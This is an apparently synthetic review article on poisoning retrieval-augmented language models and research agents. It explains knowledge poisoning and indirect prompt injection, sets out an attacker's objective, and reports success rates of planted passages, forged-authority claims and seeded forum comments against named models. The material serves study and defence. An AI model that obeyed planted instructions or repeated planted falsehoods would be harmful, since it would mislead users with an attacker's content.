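# Context-window poisoning in retrieval-augmented language models: planted text, ensembles of models, and defences

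## Retrieval, context windows and groups of models

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of text during training. That training stops at some date and leaves gaps in specialist subjects, so a model without documents can miss recent events or produce fluent but unfounded statements. Fetched documents help with both problems. Search engines that show a written answer above their links use RAG, as do AI office assistants that answer from a company's files.

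Retrieval also lets anyone who can write into the documents influence the answer without touching the model. Research on this has grown quickly. For *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 135 works from May 2020 to April 2026, of which 64 deal mainly with attacks, 56 with defences and 15 with evaluation. Some proposed defences use a group of models instead of one, and to judge them one has to know what each model reads.

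### One question through the pipeline

The library in Orrin Bay, an invented seaside town, answers questions on its website. A visitor asks what year the lighthouse opened. The library's corpus, the collection of documents the system can retrieve from, holds about 40,000 items, including old newspapers, council minutes, guidebooks and the pages of a local history wiki. One of the newspapers reports the lighthouse's opening in 1887.

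The library's software prepared this corpus in advance. It cut long documents into chunks because both the program that indexes the text and the model that writes the answer can take in only a limited amount at once, as *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) explains. An encoder then turned each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings. These are kept in a vector store, a data structure that quickly finds the embeddings nearest to a given one.

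When the question arrives, the system encodes it too and compares it with every chunk. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, an early paper on planted text, set this step out formally. In slightly simplified notation, the score of a text T for a question Q is

score(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T)),

where f encodes questions, g encodes texts (the two may be the same encoder) and Sim measures how close two embeddings lie, e.g. by the cosine of the angle between them. The system keeps the k texts with the highest scores, the "top k". With k set to 3, the library's search might return the newspaper report at 0.83, a guidebook at 0.80 and a wiki page at 0.78, and leave behind a council minute about repainting the tower at 0.61. The score reflects closeness of subject. It does not depend on who wrote a text or on whether the text is true, so a mistaken guidebook can rank as high as an accurate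 one.

The three chunks now enter the context window, which is all the text a model reads to produce an answer, including the question, the instructions and the retrieved documents. Most systems simply join these texts together. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025), for example, writes the prompt as the question followed by the k documents, (q, d₁, …, dₖ). The model then draws each token of its answer from a probability distribution that depends on the whole prompt and the tokens already written. The draw is random, to a degree the developer can adjust, so the same prompt may lead to different answers on different runs. In the library's case, the model answers 1887, perhaps with a link to the newspaper.

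*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) distinguishes "early fusion", where the model reads all the passages at once, from "late fusion", where it processes them one by one and the system then combines the results. The choice affects security because, in early fusion, a single passage can change how the model interprets all the others.

Xu and colleagues divide the retrieval-augmented pipeline into six stages: outside sources, indexing, retrieval, context assembly, generation, and delivery of the answer. In 42 of the 64 attack papers, the attacker's first action is to place content in the store before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers put their main safeguard at that point.

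### One stream of text

The model receives the library's instructions, a visitor's question and some old cuttings as one sequence of tokens, although a librarian would see three different things. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A programmer can pass a value to a database in a way that ensures the database engine never runs it as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because underneath they only predict the next token, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was.

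Developers use special tokens to label where the system's instructions end and where the user's words or a fetched web page begin, and they train the model to give these parts different authority. But in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that the style of a text affects how gpt-oss-20b and other models represent who is speaking more than its label does.

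A stronger remedy changes the model itself. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every token that belongs to data, so that data and instructions differ from the model's first layer onwards. Several Qwen, Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 13 billion parameters were fine-tuned this way without special safety training, and the average success rate of instructions hidden in text fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark. This method does not solve the library's other problem, because a wrong date in a guidebook is data, and a model that correctly classifies it as data may still repeat it. Ordinary labels don't help either, since the newspaper, the guidebook and the wiki page are all labelled as retrieved material, and nothing in the format marks any sentence in them as trustworthy.

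### False evidence and hidden instructions

Suppose somebody now edits the wiki page. The new text is a planted passage, which is text that someone puts into a source so that a model will retrieve it and give the answer they want. If the passage falsely states that the lighthouse opened in 1902, this is knowledge poisoning, the planting of false statements that a model treats as evidence. The attack can work even when the model follows its instructions, because the library asked it to answer from the documents and one of them gives 1902.

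The editor could instead write a sentence telling the model to recommend a certain hotel whatever the visitor asked. This is indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a document so that a model reading it may obey them. In David C's example, a recruitment system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV ordering the system to approve it. With this kind of attack the model does depart from its task, because it treats part of the material as a command. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also distinguishes "declarative misinformation", which a factual answer adopts, from injected instructions, which redirect an application.

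The distinction affects how easily a defender can spot the passage. A command to a computer stands out more in a history of a lighthouse than a false date such as 1902 does. Zou and colleagues argued for this reason that injected instructions are less stealthy than false statements, and pointed to detectors that caught such instructions with few false alarms. David C is more cautious about lists of forbidden phrases, a simple kind of detector, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The two views are compatible, but neither gives much reason to expect detectors to catch false statements, which need not contain any instruction.

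Published categories do not always follow this distinction, so readers comparing figures need to check what the planted text did. NIST lists poisoning a RAG knowledge base as a form of indirect prompt injection because both require what it calls resource control, the ability to modify documents that a model will take in at run time. In their survey, Xu and colleagues sort attacks by where the attacker first acts, so they place a paper that inserts commands into a corpus under knowledge poisoning.

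Both kinds of planted text differ from training-data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the examples a model learns from and so changes its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. To make a model answer 1902 this way, an attacker would have to get that year into the training text before the developer trained the model, and the error could then appear in answers that involve no retrieval. Planted passages do not change the parameters. If the library removes the wiki edit and refreshes its index, the next visitor's context window will no longer contain it.

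### Four ways to combine models

If one model can read the wrong page and answer 1902, the library might ask several models and compare their answers. An ensemble is a set of model runs, or of different models, whose answers a system combines into one. A member of the ensemble is exposed if the planted passage is in its context window. What the ensemble can do about the passage depends heavily on how many of its n members are exposed, from none to all n. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studies this with agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps, often with tools or with other models. The number of exposed agents was the main variable in its experiments, which gave a false passage to none, one, two or all of three agents.

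In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model reason through the same problem many times and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. They assumed that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on an answer more often than faulty ones. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model of 2022, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems. These tests involved no retrieval, so the vote was correcting the model's own errors. If the library searches once and then samples forty answers, all forty runs read the same three chunks, so either all of them are exposed to planted text or none are.

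Researchers can break that pattern on purpose. Becker and colleagues ran three independent samples of one model, put the false passage in only some of the prompts, and took a majority vote. They compared the vote with a debate in which the same number of agents had read the passage. Without this matching, a debate with one misinformed member could look robust merely because the other two had never seen the false text.

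A **panel of different models** combines answers from models that come from different developers or differ in size and training, using a vote or a weighted score. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes majority votes over different models as well as votes within groups of identical ones. It also covers schemes that weight each answer by the confidence the model reports. One of these did slightly better than a plain count after the reported confidence was adjusted, a step called calibration. The members of a panel may or may not read the same documents. The library could send one set of three chunks to five models, in which case again either all of them see a planted text or none do. It could also connect each model to its own search engine. The documents may then differ, but five search engines can still return the same popular page, and shared pages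 weaken a vote.

**Debate over several rounds.** *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced this approach to improve reasoning and factual accuracy. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) formalise it in *Debate or Vote*. Each of N agents first answers the question independently. In round t, each agent rereads the question along with the answers it and its neighbours gave in round t − 1, then produces a new answer. An agent's neighbours may be all the other agents or only a few. In a centralised version, a single agent collects the answers and writes the update. After T rounds the system takes a vote, so a debate with T = 0 is a majority vote.

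Debaters may start from the same documents or from different ones. If the documents differ, the separation is no longer complete after the opening round, because each agent's context window then includes text that other agents wrote. An agent that read only the newspaper can see the year 1902 in another agent's answer. That agent is still unexposed in the sense used above, because it never received the planted passage, but it has encountered the claim second-hand. This can happen in the debates run by Becker and colleagues, where three agents speak in turn for up to five turns and none is instructed to deceive. The outcome is decided by a vote or, in the consensus version, by the last speaker's final answer.

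**Research agents that divide the searching.** Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product in which a lead agent breaks a question into parts and starts several subagents, which by design read different documents. Each subagent searches in its own context window and returns a condensed result, and the lead agent compiles the report from these results. Ordinary RAG fetches one set of chunks for one query, while these agents adjust their next search to what they have just found.

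In practice the overlap can be large. When Anthropic's early lead agents gave short, vague instructions, subagents duplicated one another's searches, and the company had to write more detailed rules for delegating. Better instructions do not remove overlap that comes from the web. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, observed that OmniThink, an open research system, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

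Dividing the work can also prevent a majority vote from filtering out planted text. Suppose the visitor asks for a full history of the lighthouse, and one subagent looks into the opening date, another into the architect and a third into shipwrecks. If the planted wiki page reaches only the first, one subagent in three is exposed, which would be harmless in most majority votes. But the other two return nothing about the date, so the lead agent has only one finding on it and cannot take a vote.

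### Entailment and the two rates

Being exposed to a passage and repeating it are different events, and Zhang and colleagues record them separately. They note whether the altered page reached the agent, whether the report cited it, and whether the report mentioned the thing the attacker wanted to promote. In their runs no mention occurred without exposure, so

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention given exposure).

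A defence can lower the first factor by controlling which sources the system reads, or the second by handling what it has read more carefully.

The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. If someone plants passages for 50 questions about Orrin Bay and the system gives the planted answer to 20 of them, the rate is 40%. Papers on research agents often count runs instead of questions, and the rate then depends on which runs are included. If a planted page reaches the agent in 60 of 100 runs and the planted claim appears in 30 reports, the success rate is 30% over all runs and 50% over the runs in which the page reached the agent.

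The false-positive rate is the share of honest documents that a defence wrongly rejects. A filter that rejects 30 of 1,000 honest documents has a rate of 3%. If the errors are independent, a system that uses this filter and retrieves ten honest documents per question would lose at least one of them about 26% of the time.

A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is true. "The lighthouse opened in May 1887" entails "the lighthouse opened in the nineteenth century", but not "the lighthouse was the first on this coast". This matters for any defence that checks answers against their sources, because a false text can entail a false claim. The edited wiki page entails that the lighthouse opened in 1902, just as the newspaper entails that it opened in 1887.

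## How a planted passage changes one model's answer

The library's website answers 1902 only if the search returns the edited wiki page and the model takes the date from it. Zou and colleagues state these as two conditions for a planted passage. The retrieval condition requires the passage to be among the k texts that score highest for the target question. The generation condition requires the model to give the attacker's answer when the passage is the only text it reads. In practice, the model usually reads other texts too, but a passage that produces the wrong answer alone is more likely to produce it alongside them.

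Meeting one condition achieves little without the other. One comparison attack tested by Zou and colleagues aimed only at retrieval. Its texts made up 99% of those retrieved for one set of questions, yet the model gave the attacker's answer to just 1% of the questions. Plain false statements, with nothing added to make them easier to retrieve, made up 48% of the retrieved texts and succeeded on 69% of the same questions. On another set, such statements made up 99% of the retrieved texts and succeeded every time, so how hard it is to get a planted text retrieved depends heavily on the questions and the corpus.

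### The attacker's objective

Zou and colleagues imagine an attacker who picks M target questions and, for each question Qᵢ, a false answer Rᵢ. The attacker adds N texts per question to the corpus and chooses them so as to

maximise (1/M) Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ].

Here D is the corpus before the attack, Γ is the set of all M × N planted texts, and D ∪ Γ is the corpus that contains both. E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) stands for the k texts that the retriever returns for question Qᵢ, and LLM(…) for the answer the model gives after reading them. 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The sum over i from 1 to M therefore counts the questions for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, and dividing by M gives the attack success rate. Planted texts enter the formula only through E, so even a convincing passage cannot change an answer unless it is among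 the k texts retrieved.

This attacker can add text to the corpus, e.g. by editing Wikipedia, putting up a web page, or working inside the company whose files the system searches. They cannot read the rest of the corpus, inspect the model, or send it questions. In the "black-box" setting, they also have no access to the retriever. In the "white-box" setting, they have its parameters, which is realistic when a developer uses a published retriever.

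### Five passages among 2.7 million

The experiments used three public collections of questions. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, and many HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one page. MS MARCO draws on web documents. Zou and colleagues took 100 questions with short factual answers from each collection, had GPT-4 propose a wrong answer for each question, and added five planted texts per question. The retriever, a published model called Contriever, returned five texts at a time.

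The Natural Questions corpus held 2,681,468 clean texts. In the black-box setting, with PaLM 2 writing the answers, the attack succeeded on 97% of the target questions for Natural Questions, 99% for HotpotQA and 91% for MS MARCO. Without planted texts, the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of these questions correctly, respectively.

Besides Google's PaLM 2, the tests covered OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and three of Vicuna, an open model derived from Llama. All eight models date from 2023 and are now old. Success on Natural Questions ranged from 88% to 97%. The researchers counted a success whenever the target answer appeared anywhere in the output, which slightly overcounts. When they read the answers themselves, the figure for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%. In one miscounted case, GPT-4 had credited John Williams with the music of *The Phantom of the Opera*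 in "an alternate universe" and then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber.

Five texts against 2.7 million sounds like a feat, but nearly all the clean texts were about something else and never competed. The retriever discarded everything except five texts, and planted ones took 96% of those five places. In most runs, then, the model read hardly anything that the attacker had not written. An appendix to the study by Zou and colleagues is more informative on this point, because it varies how many of the five retrieved texts are planted:

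| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

With one planted text among four clean ones, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer about half the time. Retrieving more texts offered limited protection. When the system retrieved 50 texts for each HotpotQA question, about one in ten of them planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the questions.

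### When one passage is enough

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, thought it unrealistic for an attacker to plant more texts on a question than there are genuine ones, so they restricted the attacker to one passage per question. They also checked how many useful texts that passage would compete with. For 50 Natural Questions queries in an unattacked system, they had GPT-4o-mini judge which of the top five texts were relevant to the correct answer, and for most queries it found fewer than three. A lone planted passage therefore often competes with only one or two useful texts.

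The CorruptRAG attack succeeded on 85% to 97% of the Natural Questions targets across four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini). A single black-box text from the PoisonedRAG study succeeded on 52% to 69% with the same models. Unlike PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer, but for factual questions the answer is usually public.

Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, reached a similar result with another one-document attack, AuthChain. They tested it on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and DeepSeek-V3-0324. Average success was 77.8% on Natural Questions, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 87.0% on HotpotQA. They also measured a single PoisonedRAG passage, which succeeded on 44% to 67% of Natural Questions targets. Three research groups, using mostly different models, have found that one PoisonedRAG passage succeeds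 roughly half to two thirds of the time. The newer attacks improve on that by making the passage more convincing, not by adding more passages.

When three turns of related conversation came before the target question, AuthChain's success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61%. Chang and colleagues suspect that the earlier turns supplied evidence for the correct answer.

Researchers still use the PoisonedRAG texts. *GuardRAG* (2026), a proposed defence, includes them in its tests on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as well as on older models. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) tests newer agents, but its category for poisoned retrieval and knowledge sources has only five cases per system. Four succeeded against GPT-5.5 and two against Claude Opus 4.6. Five cases are too few to rank systems, but they suggest that the problem did not end with the models of 2023. Better evidence on recent models comes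 from experiments that give a model a false document directly, without attacking the retriever.

### Why a document can outweigh memory

A model that learned the right answer in training may still repeat a document that contradicts it, partly because developers instruct it to answer from the documents it is given. The PoisonedRAG experiments, for example, used a prompt that instructed the model to answer from the supplied texts and to reply that it did not know if the answer was not there.

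In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) measured how much such instructions matter. The test used 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, sorted into three groups by views of the relevant Wikipedia page. For each question, a single sentence asserted a false answer of the right type, such as another director's name. In one version, the model read this sentence and then the question. In another, it first answered from memory and saw the false sentence in the next turn. In a further test on 100 questions, the model was instructed to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows the share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

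| Model | Obscure subjects, sentence alone | Famous subjects, sentence alone | Famous subjects, after the model's own answer | All subjects, told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

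The columns for the sentence alone come close to testing the generation condition directly, and most of these models meet it almost every time, three years after PaLM 2. At least some of them can recall the correct answer. Gemini mostly accepted the false sentence even after giving its own answer, but rejected it nearly nine times out of ten when the instruction changed. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer to essentially every question.

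Telling models to just trust their own knowledge would defeat the purpose of retrieval. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of a model trained before Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final. Its memory has Argentina as champions, and it should accept a document that contradicts this. A planted falsehood contradicts memory in the same way, so a model that always favours one source will either reject corrections or accept falsehoods. Jeripity Venkata suggests asking models to check claims from unverified sources against what they know, but notes that nobody has tested how well such a prompt works against an attacker.

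Fouilhé and colleagues measured how strongly a model favours the document's answer and the answer from its own memory at each layer. In every family of models they examined, a clear gap between the two appeared only in the second half of the network. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Minder and colleagues that a single internal direction can act as a "knob" that researchers turn to make a model follow either its context or its memory. It was still unclear whether an unedited model uses that direction to choose.

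### Familiar and unfamiliar facts

A document displaces a fact more easily when the model knows that fact poorly. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated how well a model knew each fact by asking it the question 32 times without any document and counting the correct answers. They then showed it passages in which they had altered the answer by varying amounts. For facts the model rarely or never recalled, it followed the altered passage more than 70% of the time, even when the error was extreme. For facts it knew well, it quickly stopped following the passage as the error grew.

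Their results also show that a false document can lower a model's accuracy. Claude Haiku 3.5 would have answered 48% of the questions correctly from memory, but it answered only 16% correctly when it read altered passages. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 50% to 42%.

This seems to conflict with the table above, where fame made almost no difference to most models that read the false sentence alone. The size of the errors may explain the difference, because a model can spot an absurd error more easily than a plausible one. Zhou and colleagues included absurd values, such as a census held in 2106, while Jeripity Venkata's false answers were usually plausible names. Some of the sentences that Llama 4 Maverick rejected in Jeripity Venkata's test were also absurd, e.g. one that made an Assyrian king the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

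Fouilhé and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 31 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Overall, larger models answered from memory more often. Greater familiarity with the subject had the same effect in 17 of the 31 models, but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest tested. Post-training made some families rely more on the document and others more on memory. Changing only the wording of the question shifted the rate of remembered answers by as much as 95 percentage points in one model, so a figure for how often a model follows a planted passage means little without the exact prompt.

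Sometimes a model appears to trust a document only because it has not learned the answer itself. In the same experiments, several small models almost never gave the remembered author of a book, and a check without any document showed that they didn't know the author. The library has this problem with every model, since none is likely to have learned when the lighthouse in Orrin Bay opened. Only another document can contradict the wiki page. People add retrieval largely for subjects like this one, where the model is least able to recognise a false statement.

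### Relevance, origin and agreement

Retrieved documents often contradict each other even without an attacker. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for a quarter of open-domain questions, even when the question is clear. According to *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), Wan and colleagues found that models given conflicting documents relied mainly on relevance to the question and largely ignored cues that people use, such as where a document came from. This favours a planted passage, because it was retrieved for its closeness to the question.

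A fluent passage has more effect than a bare assertion. Jeripity Venkata points to two studies that seemed to contradict each other. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages and found that models kept to their trained answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used smoothly written false passages, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to coherence but did not test this directly. Experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues offer some support. Replacing a one-line false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer, with a median rise of 19 percentage points. Length alone does not explain the rise, since unrelated filler of similar length pushed some models the other way.

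Models can also identify a better source without relying on it more. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested the two separately. In Qwen3.5-27B, information about the sources' track records moved the final choice by only about 0.7 percentage points, and the effect was no larger when the model had correctly identified the more reliable source. The same information had much more influence on other models that were about as good at identifying that source. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than evidence described as reliable.

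Claims of authority inside a passage can still strongly affect a model's answer. Chang and colleagues took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer unaided and mixed false documents with correct ones. GPT-4o gave the false answer to 17.9% of the questions when half the documents were correct, and to 2.5% when three quarters were. Agreement among correct documents therefore protected the model against ordinary false text. But when the false documents also claimed official backing, the rate with three quarters correct was 46.1%. One reading is that models respond more to a passage's claims about itself, which an attacker controls, than to separate information about its origin.

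Agreement among sources protects less than those first figures suggest, because models do not reliably distinguish several independent sources from one source repeated. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) compared distinct documents with rephrasings of a single document, all opposed to the model's initial answer. Rephrasings changed the answer more often than a comparable set of distinct documents did, although with only one or two documents, the answer began to change only when they were distinct. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) likewise found that repetition can override a model's preference for one kind of source over another. Telling Google's Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition reduced the effect but did not remove it. In the library example, the model may still answer 1887 if a newspaper and a guidebook give that date and one edited page contradicts them,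 but it could mistake three pages that copy the edit for a consensus.

### Write access and retrieval

In the poisoning studies, the researchers add the planted text to the corpus themselves, and in the studies of conflict they put it straight into the prompt, as Becker and colleagues also do with their false passages. A critic can fairly say that these experiments skip the hard part of a real attack, which is getting the text into the corpus or the prompt.

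The attack assumes that the attacker can add or change text in the corpus, which is more plausible for some corpora than others. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate by Carlini and colleagues that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, though the estimate comes from work on poisoning training data. Anyone can edit the local history wiki, but planting text in the library's scanned newspapers would take an insider. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test private collections with strict access controls, or specialist ones where somebody verifies the content.

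The poisoning studies do measure retrieval, but under conditions that favour the attacker. The planted texts are short, and each enters the database as its own entry. *Confundo* (2026) found that earlier attacks worked only where the system did not process documents first, since splitting a document into chunks can break up the planted text and make it harder to retrieve. PoisonedRAG's black-box texts also contain the target question word for word, which a filter could look for. However, the attacker did not need to guess the user's exact wording. When GPT-4 reworded the Natural Questions targets before the search, success fell only from 97% to 87%. The attack also worked in a larger corpus, with 95% success on Natural Questions targets in a database of 21 million pieces of Wikipedia.

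The results therefore support the claim that if an attacker can write to a corpus and the system selects texts mainly by similarity, a few passages, or even one, can often determine the answer to a chosen factual question. They do not show how often an outsider would succeed on the open web, where a planted page competes with many others and search engines use more signals than similarity. Laboratory tests that start with the planted passage already retrieved measure only how often the model then gives the planted answer, so tests with live search are needed to measure how often such passages are retrieved.

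An operator who checked the system's general accuracy would also have missed the attack. Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned Natural Questions system 1,000 other questions in the black-box setting. It retrieved planted texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

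## What planted text has done to web search and research agents

On the open web, planted text has no effect unless a search engine returns the page that holds it. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech found that for many subjects, research agents' searches do not lead them to different pages, even though varying the queries seems to make finding a planted page less likely. The agents write their own queries and may send dozens for one question, worded differently on each run.

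### A few pages behind many questions

The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included cancelling a cable subscription, choosing antivirus software, finding a place for brunch and investing in cryptocurrency. They chose topics where people value advice from other users and where someone could profit from manipulation, so the results do not describe web searches in general.

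User-generated content, meaning pages that members of the public can write on, made up 16.7% of the addresses that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. More than half of these pages were on Reddit. For a single page u and a set Q of questions on one topic, the researchers defined a recurrence score:

ρ(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)].

Here R(q) is the set of addresses that the agent retrieves for question q, so a page's recurrence is the share of questions for which the agent retrieves it. If 20 people ask about hotels in Orrin Bay in different words, and the agent retrieves the same forum thread for 12 of them, the thread's recurrence is 0.6 and one comment on the thread could affect 12 answers.

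In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved at least one user-generated page for two or more different questions. STORM had 163 such pages and retrieved one of them for 16 questions. Co-STORM had 54 and OmniThink had 40. Questions about cancelling a service repeatedly led to the same threads, while questions about weight-loss supplements produced only one recurring page across all three systems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities and similar publishers dominate the results for supplements. The systems also shared some recurring pages. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 in common, so a single edit to one of these could reach users of both.

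The researchers could see only which pages the commercial products cited in their reports. A December 2025 version of Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its 5,157 citations from user-generated pages, while OpenAI's Deep Research took 0.4% of its 748 citations from such pages. An agent may read pages it doesn't cite, so OpenAI's product may still read forums often.

### Altering the results and leaving the web alone

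Zhang and colleagues considered it unethical to post false text on real sites, so they used software to alter Google's results before the agents received them. If the results included the chosen page, the software added a short recommendation of an invented product or business to that page's text. Real search rankings therefore still determined whether the planted text could reach the agent. No unaltered page mentioned the invented name, so any report that included it must have taken it from the planted text.

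In the main test, the agents read snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. A typical snippet had about 25 words, and the researchers added about 13. For each topic, they altered the user-generated page that the system had retrieved most often in normal runs, so the exposure figures are close to the maximum for a single page.

| One altered page | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
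|---|---|---|---|
| Altered page reached the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report mentioned the invented name | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Cited, among exposed runs only | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Mentioned, among exposed runs only | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The study's best-known figure, 38–51%, comes from the bottom row. Zhang and colleagues describe it in their abstract as the share of reports that cite the attacker's content, but in their introduction as the rate of mentions among runs in which the search engine returned the altered snippet. The results match the introduction. Over all runs, 34–61% of reports cited the altered page and 22–37% mentioned the invented name, so someone who read only the abstract and took "cited" to mean "recommended" would overestimate how often the name appeared.

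Co-STORM cited the page every time the search returned it, because it stores every retrieved snippet in its working notes. OmniThink was the most resistant. It selects the three chunks closest in meaning to each section of its report, and the planted sentence was often not among them. With three altered pages per topic, mentions rose to between 33% and 46% of all runs, mainly because the search was more likely to return at least one of the pages.

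The main test assumes that the search engine would show the planted words in its snippet, which a person commenting on a long thread can't control. A second test avoids this assumption by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with some 130 planted words at the very end of up to three of them. The planted text made up only 0.5–3.9% of everything the agents read, yet reports mentioned the invented name in 30–53% of exposed runs, or 18–31% of all runs. (The abstract describes this test, too, as one of citation rates, and as the poisoning of an entire subreddit.) The small share of planted words did little to protect the reports, which fits Zou and colleagues' finding that one planted passage among four clean ones often prevails.

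Agents repeated some false recommendations more often than others. An invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45–100% of exposed runs, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies, although each percentage comes from only a few runs.

They later tested Co-STORM with search snippets on a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements, adapted from Reddit posts. The planted text reached Co-STORM in 99 runs, and 46 reports, 10% of the total, mentioned a compound that does not exist. The rate fell from 31% to 10% almost entirely because the planted text reached Co-STORM less often. When it did, Co-STORM mentioned the false compound about as often as it had mentioned the other invented names.

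This work did not test how long such comments would survive moderation. It also did not test newer models, since all three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024.

### Thirteen models and the same planted results

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested newer models, all from 2025 or the first half of 2026. Their framework, SearchGEO, is named after generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing web content so that AI search tools retrieve, cite or recommend it. They wrote 44 questions asking for a product or service, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with clean search results and once under each of six kinds of attack. That makes 308 cases per model, and the success rates cover the 264 attacked cases.

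The researchers used real search results that they had saved. In an attacked case, they replaced either the first of the ten results or the first three with planted pages, which the model's first search always returned. Every attacked run was therefore exposed, so the figures are comparable with the "exposed runs only" rows above, not with the rates over all runs. An attack succeeded only if the answer recommended the attacker's invented brand, a stricter criterion than that of Zhang and colleagues, who counted any mention. With clean results, no model recommended an invented brand.

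| Model | All six attacks | Forged authority | Apparent agreement | Authority plus citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
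| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
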